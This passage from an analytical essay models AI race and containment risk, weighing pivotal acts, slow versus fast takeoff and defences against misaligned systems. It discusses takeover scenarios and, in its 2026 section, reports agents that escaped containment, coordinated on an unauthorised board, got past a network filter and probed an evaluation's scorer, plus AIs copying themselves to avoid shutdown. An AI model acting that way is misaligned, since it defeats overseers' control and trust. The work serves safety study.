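Five developers that never raced, each with a 10 per cent risk, would carry a combined risk of 41 per cent. The race is therefore safer only if an aligned winner has at least a 55 per cent chance of stopping the others, or 79 per cent if the others keep racing.

Those figures are hard to reach because three things have to go right. The leader must be strong enough to stop the others, which is doubtful if they are backed by nuclear weapons. It must also decide to stop them, and then keep them stopped until developers can reliably align dangerous AI. If the chances of these are 80, 50 and 80 per cent, s is only 32 per cent, and the total risk with calm followers is 46 per cent.

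### If nobody can align the first system

Some people think s hardly matters because q is close to 1. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects the idea that the "good guys" should race to get there first. It argues that current techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, so the operators' good intentions don't affect the AI's goals. It compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but had manuals and a reactor that physicists understood.

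If q is as high as 95 per cent, stopping the others would hardly reduce the total risk. The sensible policy would then be to stop the race, as the supplement recommends.

But who wins does matter unless q is about equally high for every developer. It would matter a great deal, for example, if a careful developer could get q down to 70 per cent while a careless one stayed at 95. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), gives some reasons to expect such differences. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments before then. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. In his view, so few people have worked on alignment that we mostly don't know how hard it is.

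### One decisive act

In the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that an aligned leader must carry out a "pivotal use" while only one or a few actors have dangerous AI. This is a single very large task that prevents anyone else from building a misaligned system that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most AI.

He doesn't recommend this. Tiny machines would have to find chips all over the world, and he thinks aligning an AI for such a complicated job would be needlessly difficult. He uses the example because he thinks it slightly overestimates the power a leader would need, and because every real option he knows of is outside what people currently consider acceptable.

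He also claims that no weak system could do the job. If a task were easy enough for a harmless AI, people could probably do it now without AI. They can't, because other actors of about equal strength don't want them to. He gives the example of having GPT-4 make well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter. This might improve public debate, but Facebook's AI researchers could still destroy the world six months later. If the leader somehow stopped Facebook, an open-source project might destroy the world a year later.

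The argument is convincing about measures that only inform people, but less so about measures that governments already know how to take. Governments can inspect data centres and restrict chip sales now, but they lack the will and perhaps the staff to do it everywhere. A fairly weak AI could do much of the inspection work, and a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might persuade governments to act.

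If Yudkowsky is right, a leader can't choose q and s separately. A system that could burn all GPUs could also kill everyone, so it would be safe only if its developers had designed it well. They also couldn't train it by letting it try the real task repeatedly, since people would notice the first attempt. A leader that wants a high s must therefore build a more dangerous system, which probably means a higher q.

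He would accept a high q. He writes that he would take a powerful AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense if p is about 95 per cent, since five deployments would then almost certainly be fatal. If p is 10 per cent, a leader that accepted a 50 per cent risk to stop the others would be more dangerous than all five developers together.

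The leader would also have to survive retaliation by governments. A commenter on Andrew Critch's essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that every government on Earth would consider a team that melted the GPUs an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself militarily, the commenter says, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world.

A temporary stop could still be valuable if people used the time well. At the rate in Gan's model, two years of safety research would cut the later hazard by about 87 per cent. If all four followers in the example waited two years and then used the results, the total risk would fall from 54 per cent to 34 per cent. But much of this research requires chips, so burning every GPU would hinder the work that the stop was meant to allow.

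### A ban with the leader's help

Kokotajlo thought that a project with an aligned AI might choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects to build artificial general intelligence, even if it could take over the world instead. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.

He mentions this only as an example and doesn't explain how it would work. The leader's AI could help inspectors find secret projects, but somebody would still have to act against a government that refused to close one. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto it, and most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The leader would therefore need both governments to agree, or have to enforce the ban without the United Nations. Authorised projects would continue, and each of their deployments would still be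 a draw.

### Combining partial measures

A developer close to building transformative AI has to decide when to deploy it without knowing exactly how safe the system is or how close its rivals are. Deploying too early may cause a catastrophe, while waiting too long may let a less careful rival deploy first. AI safety researchers call this the deployment problem. It doesn't end when one developer has an aligned system, since others may still deploy misaligned ones.

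Christiano thinks the leader can greatly reduce this risk without any single pivotal act. An aligned AI can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively.

If the leader has at least six months before anyone else can deploy a comparable system, it could use its AI to develop better alignment methods and share them with its rivals, while withholding anything that would mainly help them build stronger AI. It could also fix flaws in widely used software before a misaligned AI found them. If aligned AI were already doing much of the world's profitable work, a misaligned system would have more trouble earning money or finding allies.

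An international agency could look for dangerous projects and set tests for any system above a certain capability level. Governments that allowed inspections might get access to the leader's best AI in return. Rival companies could buy shares in one another or merge, so that each would lose less if another finished first.

None of these measures needs to work perfectly. The table below uses the earlier example, with q at 30 per cent and four calm followers that the leader doesn't stop by force.

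| What the leader achieves | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Better alignment methods halve the followers' chance of misalignment | 43% |
| Better defences contain half of the misaligned systems | 43% |
| Agreements keep two of the four followers from deploying | 43% |
| Any two of these | 37% |
| All three | 33% |
| A complete stop | 30% |

Three half-successes together reduce the risk almost as much as a complete stop would, without requiring a system that can overpower every government. This supports Christiano's view, but only if there are few followers and p is fairly low. If a hundred developers could deploy instead of four, the same three half-successes would leave a total risk of about 80 per cent. If p were 95 per cent, keeping two of the four followers from deploying would achieve almost nothing, because the other two would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's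 demand for a complete stop follows fairly naturally from his estimate of p.

Defence may be the least reliable of the three. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an attacker often has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to secure all of them. It also suggests that the world might rely less on pauses if AI could decisively favour defenders. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs*, thinks good AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack is easier and partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems with the power they needed. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

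In the example, if defences contained a tenth of misaligned systems instead of half, the total risk with all three measures would rise only from 33 to 36 per cent. Defences would matter much more with a hundred deployers, since agreements could hardly cover them all.

The combined approach tries partial measures first and leaves the use of force to governments. If those measures weren't enough, governments might have to suppress dangerous projects with cyberattacks or the threat of military force.

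### How rivals would react to the plan

A developer that plans to shut down its rivals may cause harm long before it can carry out the plan. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that if a company intended to burn the world's GPUs, other companies would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first.

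The company would also need employees willing to break property laws and violate national borders. Critch thinks this should worry its chief executive, because an employee with a different idea of the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Suppose that q and s are both 20 per cent without a plan to stop the others, which gives a total risk of 42 per cent with calm followers. A plan that raised s to 80 per cent would reduce the total risk only if q stayed below about 38 per cent. The plan could raise q as soon as rivals heard about it, but the higher s would help only if the developer won the race and its system was aligned.

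Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak, safe AI could end the danger on its own. He concludes that many institutions should work together to end it. In his example, states and companies make the internet much more secure and build a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several countries design, build and install different parts of the network, so no single company imposes it on the world.

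Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

Other commenters objected that a false alarm would destroy innocent people's equipment, and that if the suspected AI were in China or Russia, an American system might have to attack another nuclear power. They also argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex and frequently updated, so a sufficiently capable AI could probably hack it.

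These are serious objections to the network, but they don't show that one company should act alone. Several governments would have to agree before using the network, which would make it harder for any one of them to abuse. But governments could hardly negotiate and build it within a few months, so it would be of little use in a fast takeoff unless they had started well before.

### What the winner might do with its power

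Christiano points out that an AI company strong enough to close every rival project could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world secretly and how strongly governments would respond. Ordinary political influence seems more promising to him. He admits that persuading governments to restrict AI this much would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

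Alignment does not protect against this danger, because the developers themselves may intend to rule. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse to cooperate. A leader whose AI did these people's work would have less to fear from their refusal. If the AI had also stopped every rival project, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist with.

The formula counts a dictatorship by the first developer as a success if no AI was misaligned. In the example, a leader that is certain to stop the others reduces the risk of misalignment to 30 per cent. If a leader whose AI is aligned has a 16 per cent chance of making itself a permanent dictator, the chance of either disaster is about 41 per cent, the same as the risk of misalignment from five developers that never raced. Some people would not consider a dictatorship as bad as extinction, and somebody might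 also seize power in a world with five developers. But abuse of power could easily cancel out the benefit of stopping later deployments.

One extreme measure Byrnes considers is a friendly AI that doesn't let people correct it, which might defend the world against bad AIs. A would-be dictator couldn't simply order such an AI to serve him, but its developers also couldn't fix any mistake they had made in its goals.

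### Why a leader might hold back

The leader may well decide to do nothing drastic, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly. Destroying other companies' computers is a crime in most countries, and a developer's own staff or government might prevent it.

The leader would also have to trust its AI, because ordering a misaligned system to disable every rival project would give it an excellent opportunity to take control. A careful developer would want to spend longer checking the system before giving that order, but its rivals would be catching up in the meantime.

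Caution is therefore likely to lower both q and s. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system and, if its system is aligned, a 20 per cent chance of stopping the others. For a reckless developer, these chances are 50 and 90 per cent. With four calm followers, the total risk is 52 per cent if the reckless developer comes first but 35 per cent if the careful one does, even though the careful one will probably let the others deploy.

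## What happens if several developers stay level for years

If no developer gets far enough ahead to stop the others, developers keep deploying new systems, and each new system joins several others of about the same strength. Some of these systems will probably be misaligned. Whether a misaligned system causes a catastrophe depends on how well other developers, their AI systems and governments can contain it.

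### Christiano's slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known description of such a world. It defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent annual growth and four years at about 19 per cent, so even a slow takeoff would transform the world quickly. In a fast takeoff, annual growth might jump from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without a period of 30 per cent growth in between.

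Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that transformed it. The earlier developer would have had six months of enormous profits. Military power should follow the same pattern. By the time a system strong enough to dominate today's world arrived, rivals would already have AI that was nearly as good and similarly advanced weapons.

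Human evolution seems to contradict this. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky responds to the essay almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that weaker AI will come first but denies that it will have nearly as much effect. In a nuclear reactor, a small change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces has a large effect. If the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and if it is 0.999, the number shrinks by about the same factor. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait,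 while one that can hide everything can act. Yudkowsky also thinks regulation and bureaucracy will keep weaker AI from doubling the economy, so he expects fairly normal growth until the world suddenly ends.

Christiano thinks the feedback in AI research will build up more gradually. AI will first make the whole field twice as productive. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. AI should therefore overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is already thousands of times faster. But he considers a sudden takeoff very likely if people can't or won't use AI for AI research and then one day start. A ban on automated AI research, even if meant to prevent a sudden takeoff, could therefore cause one if it later collapsed.

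So far, AI coding has developed much as Christiano predicted in 2021. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on programming well before any takeoff. Trailing developers have also stayed within months of the leaders. But Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens above a threshold that no system has crossed, so this record is only weak evidence against it.

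He also objects that the rivals in Christiano's scenario can defend themselves with their best AI only if they have aligned it. This matters for containment because a careful developer could have a system as capable as a reckless developer's and still not dare to use it.

### The containment factor

If a misaligned deployment defeats containment only with probability d, the repeated-risk formula becomes

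risk = 1 − (1 − p·d)^N

The table assumes that each deployment has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned.

| Chance that a misaligned system defeats containment (d) | Risk after 5 deployments | Risk after 20 | Risk after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 15% | 7% | 26% | 78% |
| 50% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 100% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

We can compare this with a fast takeoff in which only one developer deploys. Suppose racing has raised the chance of misalignment to 30 per cent, and a misaligned system would have a 90 per cent chance of defeating containment because it is far ahead of every other AI. The risk that a misaligned system defeats containment is then 27 per cent, provided that an aligned winner would stop everyone else from deploying.

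Twenty calm deployments are safer than that single deployment if d is 5 per cent, and much more dangerous if d is 50 per cent. The two worlds are equally risky when d is about 16 per cent. This break-even value rises to about 61 per cent with five calm deployments and falls to about 3 per cent with a hundred. We therefore can't tell which world is safer from the number of deployments unless we also know how likely containment is to fail.

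Developers may still race in a slow takeoff. Beren Millidge argues in a January 2026 essay that racing becomes much less important when nobody can gain a decisive advantage, because a developer that arrives a few months late loses some market share but survives. But *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) describes many developers in many countries working at breakneck speed, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry drowns out concern about the survival of the species. They behave as if being first matters a great deal, even though nobody has got far ahead. If all twenty developers raced and each had a 30 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system, the total risk would be 26 per cent even with d at 5 per cent, almost the same as for the single raced deployment.

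### What could keep misaligned systems contained

A slow takeoff gives people a chance to learn from systems that fail without destroying everything. Millidge points out that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error on earlier models, developers found methods that worked reasonably well. He thinks almost no hard problem has ever been solved without this kind of feedback.

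He compares misaligned AIs to criminals, who make up a significant part of the human population but don't dominate it because enough other people cooperate to control them. If defence is about as easy as attack, or easier, a population of mostly aligned AIs could likewise restrain a rogue AI and shut it down.

An AI with even a small lead might face a coalition of its rivals. Millidge uses the example of strategy games such as *Civilization*, where larger empires grow faster and a single human player usually ends up far ahead of the computer-controlled players. When several people play one another, they anticipate this and join forces against the strongest player, who may be able to beat any one rival but not three at once. Millidge expects AIs to do the same unless growth is extremely fast.

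Such a coalition might not protect people, though. Several misaligned AIs could keep one another in check for decades without any of them caring about human interests. The balance would prevent any one AI from ruling the world, but humans would still have lost control of it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a related reason to expect fewer attacks when there are more AIs. In a later version of their timing model, an AI compares the value of attacking with the value of leaving its rivals alone. An AI that values victory at 1, a failed attack at 0 and peace at 0.6 attacks only if it thinks its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. It would attack a single rival that it had an 80 per cent chance of defeating, but it would not attack four such rivals, because its chance of defeating all four would be only 41 per cent if the individual chances were independent.

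An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has even more reason to be cautious, because a stronger AI might attack it while it prepares to attack. Peace also becomes more attractive if the AIs can gain from trading with one another. But an AI that expects to be shut down or replaced soon has little to lose, so it might attack even with a poor chance of success.

People could make attacks harder too. Developers could find and repair weaknesses in their systems before releasing them, which would give defenders a head start. Limiting the resources available to AIs could also help, even if it slowed attack and defence equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the second AI is 51 units behind. The defence is ready after 101 units, one unit too late. If scarce resources make both take 50 per cent longer but the second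 AI is still 51 units behind, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready after 126.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for that path and reports that the case was stronger than expected. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes more hesitantly that a slow takeoff is probably more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer, partly because AI would already have changed the economy and society a great deal before the most dangerous systems arrived. The institutions that have to contain those systems might therefore be different from today's.

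### Why containment might fail

Being level with the leader doesn't protect a developer if attacks are quicker to prepare than defences. In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if an attack takes a day to prepare and a defence takes a week, the first AI to move wins even if both started at the same moment.

They think this is fairly likely in cyberwarfare, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose a network has 100 weaknesses, all equally hard to find, and the attacker and the defender each find one. The attack succeeds if they find different ones, which has a 99 per cent chance of happening. If the defender has already repaired 90 of them, the attacker's discovery has only a 10 per cent chance of being useful. The value of d may therefore depend on how much defensive work people do before a dangerous system appears.

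The risk also depends on how many of the other systems are aligned. If a single misaligned system would be fatal, correlation between developers' failures lowers the risk. But if people rely on aligned systems to contain misaligned ones, correlation can raise it.

Suppose that five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system, and that the aligned systems can contain the misaligned ones as long as most of the five are aligned. It would then take at least three misaligned systems to cause a catastrophe.

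| Relationship between the developers' failures | At least 1 of 5 misaligned | At least 3 of 5 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Correlated as in the earlier beta distribution | 21% | 8% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 10% |

If the systems' failures are fully correlated, the risk of catastrophe falls from 41 to 10 per cent when one misaligned system is enough to cause it, but rises from about 1 to 10 per cent when it takes three. Supporters of a slow takeoff who expect other AIs to defend against misaligned ones therefore need developers' systems to fail in different ways.

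Dung and Mai make a similar point about defence in depth, the strategy of using several alignment techniques so that one still works if another fails. If the techniques fail under the same conditions, adding more of them helps much less than it appears to.

Making AI systems more varied would make developers less likely to fail together, and an attacker might also need a separate method for each rival. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that variety could make alignment harder, since a technique that worked on one system might not work on the next. Each developer might therefore be more likely to fail.

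Misaligned systems might also cooperate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs can't settle their conflicts by bargaining, because each has reason to misrepresent its strength and neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Millidge thinks AIs might be better at cooperating than people, and suggests that they could avoid a war by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their power. But humans would get a share only if they still had power to bargain with, or if some of the AIs represented them.

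Aligned systems may also fight less effectively than misaligned ones, because they have to obey their developers, protect bystanders and avoid methods nobody has checked for safety. In a slow takeoff, they may have to defeat misaligned rivals of similar ability while keeping to these limits, whereas in a fast takeoff the first aligned system only has to be stronger than humans and their existing technology.

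### Losing control without a takeover

Humans might also lose control without any one system defeating containment. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that catastrophe will come from a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and describes two other ways things could go wrong.

In one scenario, AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crimes, which are easier to measure than how safe people are, and the AI might do this partly by making crimes harder to report. If companies and governments everywhere pursued such targets with ever more powerful AI, people could gradually lose their ability to steer society, even as the figures improved.

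In Christiano's other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well because that is how they gain it. They could spread through the economy for years without causing trouble. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause a few automated systems to fail, putting others in situations they had never encountered in training. A system that would have been shut down if it had misbehaved on its own might now have more to gain from seizing resources than from behaving well. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, and it could happen without the systems planning it together.

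People might not see a takeover coming. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that AIs would be numerous, think quickly and know far more than any person about the fields they worked in. Today, someone who deploys an AI often has to understand the task quite well, but AIs could do the deploying too. Perhaps no human would then understand how the whole arrangement worked.

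*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI being the cause. In one, companies automate their management and production to keep up with competitors. They trade with one another until they no longer need anything from people. Their factories gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. If one company stopped, others would take its place.

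Alignment might prevent this. A fully automated company could be as efficient as its competitors and still spend its profits on what its shareholders wanted, which would presumably include breathable air. The outcome would require either that the companies' AIs stop serving their owners or that the owners be unable to agree on rules that protect everyone. Pollution is an example of the second, although governments have reduced many kinds of it.

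Competition could still make aligned systems less influential over time. Millidge worries that AIs that devote some of their effort to helping people will fall behind those that devote all of it to growth. Suppose misaligned systems start with a tenth of all resources and double them each year, while aligned systems grow only 1.8-fold because they also help people. The misaligned systems would hold half of all resources after about 21 years. If both groups grew by those factors each month instead, this would take about 21 months. Governments could slow this by taxing or restricting systems that ignored human interests, as long as those governments could still enforce the rules.

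The formula with d leaves out this kind of gradual loss of control. With twenty deployments and a d of 5 per cent, it gives a risk of 9.5 per cent. Adding an independent 20 per cent chance of losing control gradually would raise the total to 28 per cent, about the same as for the single raced deployment. So a slow takeoff could lose its whole advantage even if people contained nearly every misaligned system.

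### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI agents reached real organisations' computers in 2026, and people contained all the known cases before they caused a catastrophe. In the most extensive case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then acted to contain them.

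METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. But these agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident is not evidence that different developers' systems would work together.

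Others learned from the attack. It prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models, and both companies then paused some of their training. None of this could have happened if the first failure had been fatal.

But the learning was slow and incomplete. Hugging Face reported the attack before the company running the agents knew it was responsible, and Anthropic took months to notice its earliest break-in. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. By then, OpenAI had spent two months dealing with the consequences of the first escape.

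Despite these cases, d could still be fairly high. If we count Anthropic's four break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face as five misaligned deployments, people contained all five, but there would be a 5 per cent chance of that even if d were 45 per cent. The cases were also not independent, since several came from the same faulty test setup.

The agents also had little reason to resist containment. METR concluded that those attacking Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the computers they ran on. A system that aimed to keep running would try to copy itself elsewhere before it was shut down, and a more capable one might do so unnoticed.

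Containment could therefore work well for years and then fail as systems improved. Suppose each of twenty deployments has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and d is 5 per cent for the first five deployments, 10 per cent for the next five, 20 per cent for the next five and 40 per cent for the last five. After ten deployments, the cumulative risk is only about 7 per cent, and people may well have contained a misaligned system or two. Over all twenty, the risk is 32 per cent, and the last five deployments account for about half of it.
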